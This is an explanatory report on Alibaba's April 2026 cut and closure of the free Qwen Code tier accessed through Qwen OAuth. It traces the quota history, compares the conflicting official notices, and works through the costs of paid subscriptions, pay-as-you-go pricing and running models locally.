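# The end of free Qwen Code access through Qwen OAuth in April 2026

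## What Qwen Code was and what its users got free

Until 13 April 2026, users of Qwen Code, a coding program from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, could send 1,000 free requests a day to the company's servers. On that date Alibaba cut the limit to 100, and two days later it closed the free service.

Qwen, the Alibaba team that makes Qwen Code and the Qwen language models, lists both changes in the project's README, the file that introduces software to its users. Anyone can still download Qwen Code, change its source code and connect it to a model. But the model has to run on somebody's hardware, and until April Alibaba let anyone with a qwen.ai account use its hardware for free.

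### How one task turns into many requests

Qwen Code is a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code over many steps. It runs in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. The model is separate from the program and usually runs on a distant server. The program sends it text, receives text back and acts on the reply. Each exchange is called a request, or an API call (an API is a way for one program to use another).

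Suppose a programmer asks the program to fix a date function that fails a test. The program sends the model this message and a list of available commands in its first request, and the model replies with a command to run the tests. The program runs them and sends the error message in a second request. The model replies with the name of a file to open, and the program sends the file's contents in a third. The model then returns an edit, which the program applies and reports in a fourth. The model replies with a command to run the tests again, and the program sends the result in a fifth. Only the reply to this fifth request is a message to the programmer, saying that the bug is fixed.

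That is five requests for one small bug, and a change that touches a dozen files takes far more. Alibaba Cloud's guide *Qwen Code*, last updated on 30 March 2026, attributes the program's heavy consumption to the fact that one instruction may set off several calls. Qwen Code also draws up a plan and asks the user's permission before it creates or runs files. According to *Qwen3's Agentic Advance*, training by trial and reward for Qwen3-Coder, the model for which Qwen first built the program, included tasks that took several rounds of tool use.

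A single task can take several requests, so a daily quota of requests covers fewer tasks than its number suggests. At five requests each, 1,000 a day would cover 200 small bugs. That is more than anyone fixes by hand in a day, but an agent left running could get through that many.

### Where the program came from

Qwen adapted Qwen Code from Gemini CLI, Google's open-source agent for the terminal, whose own free service Google has also closed. The launch post, which survives in a copy at scriptagc.wasmer.app, called Qwen Code a "research-purpose CLI tool" (a CLI is a command-line interface, operated by typing). In the README, Qwen still credits Google's team and describes its own main contribution as work on the parser, the part of the program that picks the commands out of the model's text. Models differ in how they format a command, such as one to open a file, so a parser made for Gemini's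 output can misread Qwen's.

At launch, Qwen Code had no free service to sign in to. Users had to enter a server address, a model name and an API key, which is a secret code that identifies an account to a model provider and lets it bill for use. The post's example used Alibaba's server and a model called qwen3-coder-plus. The program sent requests in OpenAI's format, which many other providers also accept, so another provider's address would also have worked. Qwen Code therefore never depended on Alibaba's servers to function, which mattered when the free access ended in 2026.

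Browser sign-in came a little later, on 8 August 2025, through pull request 225 (a proposed change to the project's code), according to ai-suka's *Qwen Code Free Tier Discontinued* (2026). The project calls this sign-in method Qwen OAuth, after OAuth, a common standard that lets a program use a person's account without being given the password.

### Four things that "free Qwen" can mean

People who wrote that Qwen was free, or had stopped being free, could have had any of four things in mind.

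There is the program, which is open source: its licence lets anyone use, change and share it, including commercially. The closure left this alone.

Qwen also published the weights of Qwen3-Coder, which are the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone can download them for free from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and run the model on a computer with enough memory. The largest version has 480 billion parameters, so at one byte each it needs about 480 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary laptop has. Smaller models fit on more modest machines, and the README includes instructions for running one with 32 billion parameters at home. The smaller models lose some quality. On Terminal-Bench, a test of work in the terminal, Qwen reports 37.5% for Qwen Code with the 480-billion-parameter model and 31.3% with a 30-billion-parameter version.

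A company can publish a model's weights and still forbid some uses of them. The European Open Source AI Index, which grades models by how much their makers disclose, lists Qwen3-Coder under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. It also reports that Alibaba has not documented the training data or released the base model, the version from before the final rounds of training. Qwen's README calls the model open source, but "open weights" would be more exact.

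The last part is inference, which means running a trained model to produce an answer. Every request uses computing time that somebody has to pay for. The free tier supplied only inference on Alibaba's servers. An Apache licence covers what people may do with a file they have downloaded, but it doesn't require Alibaba to run the model for them.

The distinction is less clear with newer models. In February 2026, Alibaba announced that it had open-sourced Qwen3.5, including a model with 397 billion parameters. It also offered a hosted model called Qwen3.5-Plus. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found this "a little confusing" and quoted an explanation from Junyang Lin, a researcher at Qwen. According to Lin, Plus is the hosted version of the 397-billion-parameter model, with web search and a tool for running code added. It can handle 1 million tokens (pieces of text, often shorter than a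 word, in which providers measure use), while the published model natively handles 256,000. Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Plus (hosted 397B-A17B)*, an entry in that research institute's database of models, lists the hosted version as closed-weights. A user who lost the free tier could therefore download a model closely related to the one behind it, but not the same product.

### Signing in

Setting up Qwen OAuth took about a minute. Before the closure, Qwen's official guide, *Authentication*, recommended it over an API key as the simplest way to start. The user typed a command, chose Qwen OAuth from a menu and logged in on a page that opened in the browser, and the program handled the remaining setup.

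AISBF, a program by outside developers, distributes requests among many model providers. Its *Add Qwen OAuth2 provider support* (2026) reproduces this whole process. The program first generates a random secret and sends Qwen's sign-in server a hash of it, a scrambled form from which nobody can work out the original. The server returns a short code and the address of a web page, and the program waits while the user logs in there and approves the connection. The program then sends the original secret, the server checks it against the hash, and the program receives a token (here a digital pass, not a piece of text). Somebody who intercepts the short code still cannot collect the token without the secret.

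The program stores the pass in a file on the user's computer and attaches it to every request. Passes expire, so AISBF's version fetches a new one when the old one has 30 seconds left, without the user noticing. Instructions on the documentation host Mintlify describe the file as encrypted, which is doubtful because Roo Code, another coding agent, could use the same login by reading the file directly. Roo Code's page on the subject, *qwen code*, also gives a different file name from Mintlify's.

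Qwen's guide warned that browser login usually fails where there is no browser, such as on a remote server or in the automated systems that test code after each change, and it directed those users to API keys. The free tier was thus meant for a person at a keyboard, but only the first login required someone to be present. In early April 2026, Qwen announced that users could now operate Qwen Code by message from Telegram, WeChat or DingTalk, and could schedule repeated tasks. One of its examples was checking every 30 minutes whether a project's tests pass. That is 48 runs a day, or 240 unattended requests if each run makes five.

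### Which models the free tier reached

Users of the free tier had little control over which model answered them. By April 2026, requests could use the name "coder-model", a label that Alibaba could assign to any model it chose. AISBF's notes of 9 April match the label to Qwen3.6-Plus. Alibaba could move the label to a newer model without users having to install or change anything.

The model behind the login, and perhaps behind the "coder-model" label, was upgraded over time. Roo Code's page lists two models from the Qwen3-Coder generation, qwen3-coder-plus and the faster qwen3-coder-flash. Polymech's *Implement Qwen OAuth quota tracking* records a test of 14 model names on the free service, in which the server accepted only qwen3-coder-plus. The test suggests that free users could not choose freely from Alibaba's catalogue, but it did not include "coder-model", so it does not show which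 model that label would have returned. AISBF lists three general-purpose models as available through the same login. The server refused all three in the Polymech test, but the two programs sent their requests to different addresses.

The evidence that free users had Qwen3.5-Plus, which Alibaba released on 16 February 2026, is thinner, and none of it comes from Alibaba. Mintlify's instructions include a sample screen of the model running under Qwen OAuth, and ai-suka lists it among the models free users had. Qwen3.6-Plus was announced as free in Qwen Code in Qwen's weekly update of early April, with 1,000 calls a day and a 1-million-token context window, and AISBF's notes agree. The README's entry for that release, dated 2 April, mentions only paid-style access with an API key but does not rule out free access.

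The amount of text each free request could hold is less certain. Qwen and Roo Code both gave a limit of 1 million tokens, but the Polymech test measured about 32,000. That was a single outside test, and Alibaba may have changed the limit between models.

### The quota before April 2026

ai-suka puts the free quota at 1,000 requests a day from the beginning. It was twice that. The project's README of 28 August 2025 offered 2,000 a day and up to 60 a minute, and Roo Code gave the same two figures. *try qwen-code*, a programmer's notes in Chinese on the early version 0.0.7, begins with the advertised 2,000 free requests as the reason to try the program. The same notes point to a second free route, an API key from the model-sharing site ModelScope, which also came with 2,000 a day.

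Roo Code added that the offer had no token limit and was "available during a promotional period". Anyone who read its page in 2025 was therefore warned that the offer might end. But the page gave an outside developer's understanding of the terms, and it doesn't prove that Alibaba gave its own users the same warning.

The free quota fell to 1,000 requests per day in early February 2026. NewReleases' *github QwenLM/qwen-code v0.10.0-preview.0*, a copy of the project's release notes that existed by 6 February, lists change 1730 as "Reduce Qwen OAuth free quota from 2000 to 1000 requests per day". GitHub, which hosts the project, numbers changes in order, and developers were commenting on change 1709 on 4 February, so change 1730 most likely dates from the same few days. NewReleases' copy of the notes for the finished version 0.10.0, from no later than 9 February, has the same line.

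Version 0.10.1 followed within days. According to NewReleases, it let users sign in with the Coding Plan, Alibaba Cloud's monthly subscription for using models in coding tools. Alibaba halved the free allowance in about the same week. The two changes may have been planned together, but release notes seldom include the reasons for changes.

The release notes also don't show exactly when the servers began to enforce the lower limit. Alibaba's servers counted the requests, and the Polymech developer found that their replies did not include the number left, so the quota display in that program could show only a question mark out of 1,000.

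The quota counted requests, so a short question used as much of it as a request full of source code. At the 32,000 tokens per request that Polymech measured, 1,000 requests would come to 32 million tokens in a day. Few people can have used nearly that much, but the quota allowed it and reset every day (at midnight UTC, according to Mintlify). The limit of 60 requests a minute did little to restrict daily use, because a user could still make all 1,000 requests in about 17 minutes. By comparison, the separate free allowance in Model Studio, Alibaba Cloud's service for using models by API, was 1 million tokens for models such as Qwen3-Coder, and was available only in the Singapore region.

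The quota then stayed at 1,000 for about two months. Alibaba Cloud's guide still listed that number on 30 March, and Qwen was advertising it in early April along with its newest model. Eleven days after releasing that model, Qwen cut the quota to 100.

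## What Alibaba's notices and code changes record

Qwen announced the quota cut in a one-line entry in the project's README dated 13 April 2026, calling it a "policy update" and giving the old and new quotas. In the entry for 15 April, Qwen wrote that the free tier "has been discontinued" and listed other services users can switch to. It gave no reason in either entry.

A project's own records are good evidence of dates, wording and how the software behaved, but much weaker evidence of motive, since a company chooses what to write about its own decisions. Qwen's notices don't include the number of people who lost access.

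### How much warning users had

On 13 April, users could read that their quota had shrunk, but it is less clear whether they could also read that the service was about to close.

In a copy of the README from 30 May, the 13 April entry has no closing date. An undated post in Chinese on Juejin, a site for programmers, has a longer version of the entry, which gives the same cut but adds that the free tier will stop on 15 April 2026. The future tense suggests that the programmer copied a notice that was online before the closure. The README was probably the source, because the post's description of Qwen Code also follows the README's introduction almost phrase for phrase. If so, Qwen later shortened the entry, perhaps because the closure by then had its own entry.

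Qwen would have had to do this fairly early. An outside developer's fork, a separate copy of the whole project, has what looks like an older version of Qwen's README than the one from 30 May. It requires version 20 of Node.js, the software Qwen Code runs on, while the 30 May version requires version 22. The fork's README already has the short version of the 13 April entry.

In *qwen-proxy*, a program that made Qwen's models available to other coding tools, the developer aptdnfapt tells users that free use has ended and refers them to issue 3203. GitHub numbers issues (public discussion threads about a project) and pull requests in a single sequence. Pull request 3217 dates from 13 April, according to ai-suka, so issue 3203 must date from that day or earlier. Its age also fits an announcement made before the closure, but doesn't settle the question, because people can edit an issue or add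 comments long after opening it.

Qwen probably gave the closing date on 13 April. None of the notices gives an hour or a time zone, so the warning could have been anything from just over one day to just under three. If Qwen didn't give the date then, users got a smaller quota but no warning of the closure. ai-suka praises the process as a "gradual wind-down", but it took only two days. Anyone who had set up one of Qwen's new scheduled tasks on the free tier had very little time to move it.

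Some users may not have understood why their requests were failing. According to Qwen's weekly update of 16 April, version 0.14.5 of the program fixed a fault in which certain rate-limit errors led to "silent failure" instead of a message. The fix's number, 3246, places it between 13 and 15 April, when many people would have been hitting the lower limit. The update doesn't connect the fault to the lower limit, and the fault may have affected other providers' limits more than Qwen's own.

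Qwen may have been less open about February's halving of the quota. The change appears in the release notes but not in the README's news list, which begins on 16 February in the surviving copies. Qwen also removed the mention of free use from the README's introduction. Pkg Stats' *@qwen-code/qwen-code*, which reproduces the README of version 0.9.1, includes the free quota in the first reason to use the program. In copies from after the closure, that reason is about the choice of providers and omits the free tier.

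### What Qwen changed in the program

ai-suka attributes the quota cut to pull request 3217. That is almost certainly wrong. The title of the request, by a developer called pomelo-nwu, is "docs: update quota exceeded alternatives to OpenRouter and Fireworks". The prefix "docs" marks a change to documentation, and Alibaba's servers did the counting, so nobody could have lowered the limit by editing a help text.

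The title shows that, on the day of the cut, the project was revising its advice to people who had used up their quota. The new advice sent them to two outside companies: OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many model providers, and Fireworks AI, which runs models on its own service. After a tenfold cut, many more people would run out of requests and need that advice. If a small bug takes five requests, the daily quota of 100 covers 20 bugs, and a larger change could use it up in an afternoon.

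The closure came with the developer tanzhenxin's pull request 3291, whose title includes "2026-04-15 cutoff". The only detailed description of the request is in an ai-suka article written by an AI agent. That article gets the original quota and the purpose of request 3217 wrong, so each point in its account of request 3291 needs checking against other records.

According to ai-suka, the change made Qwen Code display a warning whenever someone started it with a Qwen OAuth login already set up. The warning gave 15 April as the end date of the free tier and included an instruction to type /auth and choose another provider. The program kept the stored login and continued sending requests with the old sign-in token until Alibaba's server rejected one.

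For new users, Qwen OAuth moved to the bottom of the sign-in menu and was labeled "Discontinued". Choosing it now opened another warning instead of the login page.

The warning itself is well documented. By May it was at the top of *try qwen-code*, the programmer's notes in Chinese, and Qwen's README lists it under common problems. The version from ai-suka directs users to the Coding Plan, OpenRouter, Fireworks AI "or another provider", while the version in the notes lists only the Coding Plan and another provider. Qwen may have shortened the message later, or the program may have had two versions.

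ai-suka also reports that the change touched 27 files, seven of them translations of the program's messages, including one into French. This fits with the weekly update, in which Qwen announced French as a new language that same week. A further part of the change stopped the program from automatically adding web search through DashScope, Alibaba's API for its models. Free users presumably lost that search along with the model, but no other record confirms it.

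These changes were in the program on the user's computer, so they reached only people who installed a new version, most likely 0.14.5. NewReleases' *github QwenLM/qwen-code v0.14.5-nightly.20260418.418acc548* (2026) lists the changes between 0.14.5 and 18 April, and request 3291 isn't among them, which suggests that 0.14.5 already included it. Somebody with an older version would have seen no warning at startup and could have learned of the closure only when the server refused a request.

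The same list includes request 3325, which updated the documentation of sign-in methods "to reflect OAuth discontinuation". Its number is higher than 3291, so its author opened it on 15 April at the earliest. Qwen therefore revised this part of its documentation within three days after announcing the closure.

### The sign-in code that stayed

Qwen did not remove the code for browser sign-in. According to ai-suka, the team kept it to reuse for paid tiers. If that is right, Alibaba wanted to end free use, not browser sign-in itself, and paying users might later be able to sign in that way.

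The Qwen authentication guide, in a version from after the closure, still lists Qwen OAuth as one of three sign-in methods, under a heading that marks it as discontinued. It also keeps the old list of benefits, such as not having to manage an API key, and the instruction to start the program and follow the steps in the browser. This is consistent with the code still being there, but it is not evidence of a plan for paid tiers, which neither the guide nor the README mentions. Developers also leave unused code in place simply because removing it takes work and can break other things.

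### The reason Alibaba gave

According to *Is Qwen Code Still Free?*, Sean's guide for users who had lost access, the reason stated in the GitHub issue on the policy change was a "product strategy adjustment", meant to bring free usage and its costs under better control. The issue is probably number 3203.

Sean's quotation about strategy and costs is safer treated as a paraphrase than as Alibaba's precise wording, because Sean's other quotations are loose. Sean quotes a README sentence that the free tier "has been discontinued on April 15, 2026". That sentence isn't in the surviving copies. It looks like a blend of two that are, one that the free tier "has been discontinued" and a later one that Qwen OAuth "was discontinued on April 15, 2026". Sean also reports that the official documents call running a model at home the "recommended free alternative". The README explains how to do that,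 but the word "recommended" there applies to API keys. Sean may have seen other versions of these pages.

Even if the wording is exact, it explains little. "Product strategy adjustment" could describe almost any decision about a product. The mention of usage and costs is plausible and more specific, but the quotation contains no figures. A company could write the same sentence if free use had grown beyond what it could afford, if the cost had stayed level but it now preferred to use the hardware for paying customers, or if a small number of heavy users were taking most of the capacity.

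### What existing users could still do

Qwen gave conflicting answers on whether people who had already signed in could continue using the free access. The weekly update said existing users could "continue using their remaining quota". The authentication guide says stored tokens "may continue working briefly, but new requests will be rejected".

The guide's sentence is unclear on its own, because a token is useful only for making new requests. It may mean that the server would accept old tokens for a short while and then stop. The weekly update is also ambiguous. If "remaining quota" meant what was left of the daily quota on 15 April, it was at most 100 requests, and fewer for many people, which was enough for a few hours of work. It could also mean that existing users would keep their 100 requests a day for some time, but Qwen gave no end date for this, and nothing in the README supports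 it.

ai-suka's description of the code fits either reading, because the program left the decision to the server. aptdnfapt's notice warns of 401 errors, the standard reply of a web server that doesn't accept a user's credentials. Servers normally answer a user who has merely run out of quota with a different code, 429. So Alibaba did at some point stop accepting the logins themselves. The notice has no date, and the records don't establish whether that happened within hours of the closure or days later.

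### Where Qwen sent its users

The documents also differ on replacements. The weekly update first recommends Model Studio, under its Chinese name Bailian, with payment by use. The README entry for 15 April and the authentication guide both begin with the Coding Plan, a monthly subscription that the weekly update doesn't list.

| Document | People already signed in | Replacements, in the order given |
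|---|---|---|
| README, entry of 15 April | No mention | Coding Plan, OpenRouter, Fireworks AI, own API key |
| README, section on signing in | Should switch | API key from Model Studio or another provider (recommended), Coding Plan |
| Weekly update, 16 April | Can use their remaining quota | Model Studio, pay-as-you-go (recommended), OpenRouter, Fireworks AI |
| Authentication guide | Stored logins may work briefly | Coding Plan, OpenRouter, Fireworks AI, another provider |

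The difference affected both what users paid and how they set up the program. A subscription costs the same every month regardless of use, whereas pay-as-you-go costs almost nothing in a quiet week and can become expensive when an agent works for hours. The two also need different keys and server addresses, so somebody who followed one document and then the other would have had to set up the program twice. Qwen did not explain why the documents differed. The most likely cause is that different people wrote them, though Alibaba may also have been undecided about which product it wanted former free users to buy.

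All of the documents direct users to Alibaba's paid services, but also allow for other companies' services. According to the weekly update, Model Studio has qwen3.6-plus, the model Qwen had offered free two weeks earlier, so users could return to it if they paid. The README also explains how to run a model locally without a key or account, but Qwen did not include that option in its closure notices.

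The README entry for 15 April tells users to run `qwen auth`. Qwen has since removed that command, according to the authentication guide, and anyone who types it now gets a notice with the current methods. The README's section on signing in has the instruction that still works, which is to start the program and type `/auth`.

Alibaba Cloud was much slower to correct its own help pages. A copy of one from 12 May, 27 days after the closure, still has a section headed "Qwen OAuth (1,000 free calls per day)", with steps for signing in, and reflects neither the closure nor the cut to 100. It is the latest dated official statement of the old offer, but it is poor evidence that anyone could still use it, given the README, the warning in the program and the 401 errors. Most likely nobody had updated the page. A newcomer who followed its steps in May with the current version of Qwen Code would have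 found Qwen OAuth at the bottom of the menu, marked as discontinued.

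## What the replacements cost and allow

Former free users who wanted Alibaba to keep running the model could take out a monthly subscription or pay by the amount of text processed. Knowing how much work a request does helps in comparing either option with the free tier. Alibaba Cloud estimates 5–10 requests for a simple task and 10–30 or more for a complex one in its *Coding plan overview*, the subscription's help page for customers in China.

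| Offer | Requests a day | Simple tasks | Complex tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free tier until early February 2026 | 2,000 | 200–400 | 67–200 |
| Free tier until 13 April | 1,000 | 100–200 | 33–100 |
| Free tier, 13–15 April | 100 | 10–20 | 3–10 |
| Coding Plan Lite | 600 on average | 60–120 | 20–60 |
| Coding Plan Pro | 3,000 on average | 300–600 | 100–300 |

Someone who used the agent to fix a few bugs in the evening might not have noticed the cut to 100, but heavy users with complex work could have run out after three tasks. They could have run out even sooner, since "or more" sets no upper limit.

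### The Coding Plan

The Pro version of the Coding Plan costs $50 a month, or ¥200 (about $29) in China. Subscribers can make up to 90,000 requests a month, 45,000 a week and 6,000 in any five hours. The five-hour limit averages one request every three seconds, which one person with one agent would rarely reach. The monthly quota is three times what the free tier offered in early April, but only one and a half times what it offered until February.

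Alibaba Cloud used to sell a cheaper version called Lite. The 17 March edition of its *Coding Plan overview* (2026) for international customers lists Lite at $10 a month for 18,000 requests, with limits of 9,000 a week and 1,200 per five hours. In China it cost about $6 a month, with the first month at about $1, according to Noqta's *Alibaba Cloud Launches Multi-Model AI Coding Subscription Starting at Just $1/Month*. Lite allowed fewer requests than the free tier, which offered 1,000 a day, or 30,000 a month. Lite customers could choose among more models, including ones from the Chinese companies Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax, but anyone who only wanted Qwen had little reason to buy Lite while the free tier existed.

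Alibaba had stopped selling Lite to new customers on 20 March, before the free tier closed. Ten days later, the next edition of Alibaba Cloud's *Coding Plan overview* (2026) still promised existing customers that they could renew or upgrade. According to the Chinese help page, Alibaba ended renewals and upgrades at 18:00 Beijing time on 13 April, the day Qwen cut the free quota to 100. Alibaba gave "a product upgrade" as the reason. Existing customers kept Lite until their paid period ran out, and then had to move to Pro or leave.

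On 15 April, the cheapest Coding Plan a former free user abroad could buy cost $50 a month. Alibaba had previously sold a Lite plan for $10, but it was no longer on sale. Sean advises readers to treat the $10 price as unverified, saying it appears to come from resellers' sites that may be confusing different products.

The Coding Plan also allows only interactive use in coding tools, and Alibaba can suspend customers who use their key for automated scripts or large batches of requests. Yet Qwen Code has a mode without a user interface, which Qwen calls "ideal for scripts, automation, and CI/CD" (CI/CD means automatic testing and release of code). A Coding Plan customer who used that mode as Qwen suggests could lose the subscription. It is less clear whether the ban covers the scheduled tasks that Qwen announced in April, which run inside a permitted tool but with nobody present. The safe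 choice for unattended work was to pay per use or switch to another provider.

Subscribers in China also authorize Alibaba to use what they send and the model's replies to improve its services and models. Alibaba keeps that permission for text already covered even if they stop using the plan. Alibaba Cloud's international site also lists "user data authorization" as a feature of the Coding Plan. For a programmer working on an employer's private code, this authorization may be a bigger obstacle than the price.

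Paying does not guarantee immediate service either. Alibaba Cloud says in its *Coding Plan FAQ* that it adjusts the number of simultaneous requests it allows according to load, so users are more likely to get errors at busy times. By November 2026 it was also releasing only a limited number of new subscriptions in China, at 09:30 each morning.

It is unclear whether the plan included Qwen3.6-Plus, the newest model on the free tier, when that tier closed. The 30 March edition predates the model and lists only Qwen3.5-Plus. By May the plan included Qwen3.6-Plus, according to Qwen Cloud's *AI coding subscriptions*, a page on Alibaba's international sales site for its models.

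### Paying by use

For pay-as-you-go, Alibaba charges one price for input, the text the program sends, and a higher one for output, the text the model writes. The cost of a request therefore depends on its length, and no published average exists for free users of Qwen Code. The example below assumes 20,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens per request, which fits under the limit of about 32,000 tokens that Polymech measured on the free service. A thousand such requests add up to 20 million input tokens and half a million output tokens:

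cost of 1,000 requests = 20 × input price + 0.5 × output price (both per million tokens)

Caixin Global's *Alibaba Releases Qwen 3.6-Plus AI Model With Enhanced Coding Capabilities* (2026) gives the launch prices in China as ¥2 for input and ¥12 for output. Alibaba Cloud's official price page, *qwen3.6-plus*, lists the same prices for the Beijing servers. At these prices, a thousand requests would cost ¥46 (about $6.70), with ¥40 for input and ¥6 for output.

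Customers of the Singapore servers paid more. LLM Gateway's *Qwen3.6 Plus* lists prices of $0.50 and $3 there, in line with Alibaba's own Singapore prices in yuan. At those prices, the same thousand requests would cost $11.50. Alibaba charges the Beijing price in Frankfurt and Virginia, so a customer with access to those servers could save about 40% by changing the server address.

In practice many people would have paid less because of caching. Each new request from an agent usually contains the conversation so far, including files the model has already read. With caching, the provider stores its processed version of that text and charges less when the text is sent again. For Qwen3.6-Plus, reading stored text costs a tenth of the normal input price. Storing text costs 25% more than the normal input price, but Alibaba Cloud charges that rate only for new text.

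If 80% of the input comes from the cache and Alibaba caches the rest, the price of the thousand requests falls from $11.50 to $4.80. The 80% is also an assumption, but it is close to the 83% in the example in Qwen Cloud's *AI token subscriptions*, a single request to Qwen3.6-Plus with about 49,000 input tokens and 573 output tokens. A thousand requests like that would cost more, about $7.90 at Singapore prices, because each is more than twice as long as the ones assumed here.

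Users could miss the caching discount by choosing the wrong model name. Alibaba offers caching for "qwen3.6-plus" but not for "qwen3.6-plus-2026-04-02", although it describes the two as functionally equivalent.

| Way of paying | 1,000 requests, no caching | 1,000 requests, 80% of input cached |
|---|---|---|
| Pay-as-you-go, Singapore | $11.50 | $4.80 |
| Pay-as-you-go, Beijing, Frankfurt or Virginia | ¥46 (about $6.70) | ¥19.20 (about $2.80) |
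| Coding Plan at $50, 30,000 requests a month | $1.67 | $1.67 |
| Coding Plan at $50, 90,000 requests a month | $0.56 | $0.56 |

For heavy users, the subscription is far cheaper than paying by usage. Somebody who had used the whole free quota every day would have paid $345 a month at Singapore prices without caching, or $144 with it, compared with $50 for the Coding Plan. Paying by usage is cheaper for light users. Ten simple tasks on each of 20 working days come to at most 2,000 requests, which would cost $23 without caching and under $10 with it. The two options cost the same at about 4,300 requests a month without caching and about 10,400 with it.

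Alibaba charges four times the normal input price for an entire request if it exceeds 256,000 input tokens. A request with 300,000 tokens, perhaps a large part of a project's code, would cost $0.60 in Singapore for input alone. The free tier would have counted it as one request, if the server had accepted it. The Coding Plan also counts usage by request, so people who send a lot of text with each one get the most out of it.

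### Why the price is not Alibaba's cost

A customer in Singapore would have paid $11.50 a day. Alibaba has not published what it costs to serve a request, so multiplying that price by the number of free users does not give Alibaba's loss.

Alibaba's prices vary too much to be a good guide to its costs. It charges far more for the same model in Singapore than in Frankfurt. In Beijing it charges half price for batches of requests that can wait. By November it was also taking 60% off two newer models in one of its subscriptions between 22:00 and 08:00. The batch and night discounts make sense if the hardware is busy at some hours and idle at others. A free request at three in the morning may cost Alibaba little more than the electricity, while one during the working day may displace a paying customer's request.

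The list price could also be above or below cost. Companies sometimes sell a new service at a loss to attract customers, and subscriptions usually rely on most people not using all they have paid for. If every Pro customer used all 90,000 requests, Alibaba would receive $0.56 per thousand requests, about a ninth of its pay-as-you-go price in Singapore, even with caching. That could mean the pay-as-you-go price includes a large margin, or that Alibaba expects few customers to come near the limit. The total cost of the free tier also depends on how many people used it and how much of their quota they used, neither of which Alibaba has published.

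### OpenRouter and Fireworks AI

OpenRouter came closest to matching the old free tier's number of requests. According to Sean, it offered the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder free, with a limit of about 50 requests a day. Anyone who had ever bought at least $10 of credit could make 1,000 a day, the same as Qwen's quota before the cut. OpenRouter allowed 20 requests a minute, compared with the 60 Qwen had advertised, but a user could still make all 1,000 in 50 minutes.

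This was the 2025 model for which Qwen first built the program, and it was older than the Qwen3.6-Plus that free users had just lost. Without the $10 purchase, users got 50 requests, which would cover five to ten simple tasks. That might be enough for casual users. The $10 was a one-time payment, so the higher limit cost less than one month of Pro.

OpenRouter also sold Qwen3.6-Plus, at $0.325 for input and $1.95 for output, according to Design for Online's *Qwen*, a listing of model prices and performance. The thousand requests in the example would cost about $7.50 without caching, 35% less than buying directly from Alibaba in Singapore. But the listing shows Alibaba as the only company running the model for OpenRouter's customers, so they still depended on Alibaba's servers.

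Qwen lists Fireworks AI as an alternative in its closure notice, but doesn't give a price or say which Qwen models Fireworks runs. Sean says Fireworks may give new customers free credit, but doesn't say how much.

### Alibaba's free quota for new customers

Alibaba still offered some free inference through Model Studio. As of 1 April, new international customers got 1 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens for models such as Qwen3-Max, valid for 90 days, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Model list* (2026). At 20,000 input tokens per request, the input allowance covers 50 requests, or five to ten simple tasks. The old free tier allowed 1,000 requests a day.

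Each model had its own quota, so users could extend the trial by switching between models. The trial was for people deciding whether to buy, and even with switching it could not have replaced the free tier for more than a few days.

The offer in China had more conditions by November 2026. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Free quota for new users*, the company required proof of identity and typically gave 1 million tokens per model, input and output combined. It had also withdrawn the quota for hundreds of older models, including Qwen3.6-Plus. When the free tokens ran out, Alibaba started charging automatically unless the customer had turned on "Free Quota Only", which was off by default. Qwen OAuth users had never faced that risk, because the free tier refused further requests once they reached its limit.

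### Running a model at home

People who download a model and run it on their own computer have no quota, no fee per request and no ban on scripts. Their code also stays on their machine. However, they need a computer with enough memory to run the model.

Qwen3-Coder-Next, an 80-billion-parameter model released in February 2026, needs about 46 gigabytes of memory at 4-bit precision or 85 at 8-bit, according to Sean. Precision here is the number of bits used to store each parameter, and using fewer bits makes the file smaller but loses some accuracy. A Mac with 64 gigabytes of memory can run the 4-bit version, but many laptops have 16 or less.

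Smaller models were getting better, too. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters and an Apache 2.0 licence, according to the instructions for SGLang, a program for running models on one's own hardware. The 8-bit version takes up about 35 gigabytes, plus some memory for the text it is working on. Like Qwen3-Coder-Next, it uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token, which makes it quick for its size, but the computer still has to hold all 35 billion.

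A local model also handles less text at once. Qwen's example of a home setup, which runs a 32-billion-parameter model, has a limit of about 131,000 tokens, compared with 1 million for Qwen3.6-Plus. That is plenty for the small bugs in this comparison but could be too little for a long session on a large project. People who already owned a suitable machine lost little when the free tier closed. For anyone else, a machine bought to avoid a $50 subscription would take years to pay for itself.

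### What was on sale by late 2026

The Coding Plan was still available in China in November at the same price and with the same quotas. New customers paid ¥39.90 for the first month if they got one of the day's places. Alibaba had also added a second subscription, the Token Plan, which charges by the amount of text.

The team version existed by 30 April, two weeks after the free tier closed, as Alibaba Cloud's *FAQ* (2026) shows. The cheapest seat costs $30 a month internationally and ¥150 in China, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Token Plan Team overview*. It comes with 25,000 credits, which Alibaba deducts according to the model and the length of each request. Alibaba promises not to train models on team customers' conversations.

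Qwen Cloud's sample request to Qwen3.6-Plus uses about 3.18 credits, so 25,000 credits would cover about 7,900 requests of that size. That is less than a tenth of the number Pro customers get for $50. At the sample's rate, 100 credits buy as much use as ¥1 does at Beijing's pay-as-you-go prices, so a Chinese team customer gets ¥250 of use for ¥150, a 40% discount. Qwen Cloud's *Token Plan* (2026) advertised about the same discount in July, when Alibaba also opened the plan to individuals outside China.

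By late November, individuals in China could choose from four sizes, listed in Alibaba Cloud's *Overview* of the personal edition.

| Personal plan | Price a month | Credits a month |
|---|---|---|
| Lite | ¥39 | 20,000 |
| Essential | ¥79 | 45,000 |
| Standard | ¥139 | 80,000 |
| Pro | ¥312 | 200,000 |

Alibaba thus again offered a cheap entry plan, which it had removed in April. At ¥39, or less than $6, the new Lite plan cost about the same as the old one had in China. But if credits are worth the same as in the team version, its 20,000 credits would cover only about 6,300 requests the size of the sample, roughly a third of the old Lite quota. At that rate, matching the free tier's 30,000 requests a month would take about 95,000 credits. The cheapest option would be the Standard plan with an extra pack of 20,000 credits, for ¥239 in total. The Coding Plan would cover three times as many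 requests for ¥200.

The conditions for individuals resemble those of the Coding Plan. Alibaba forbids automated use and uses customers' text to improve its models. Alibaba had not brought back an ongoing free service like the one it closed, apart from temporary free promotions on Qoder, another of its coding tools.

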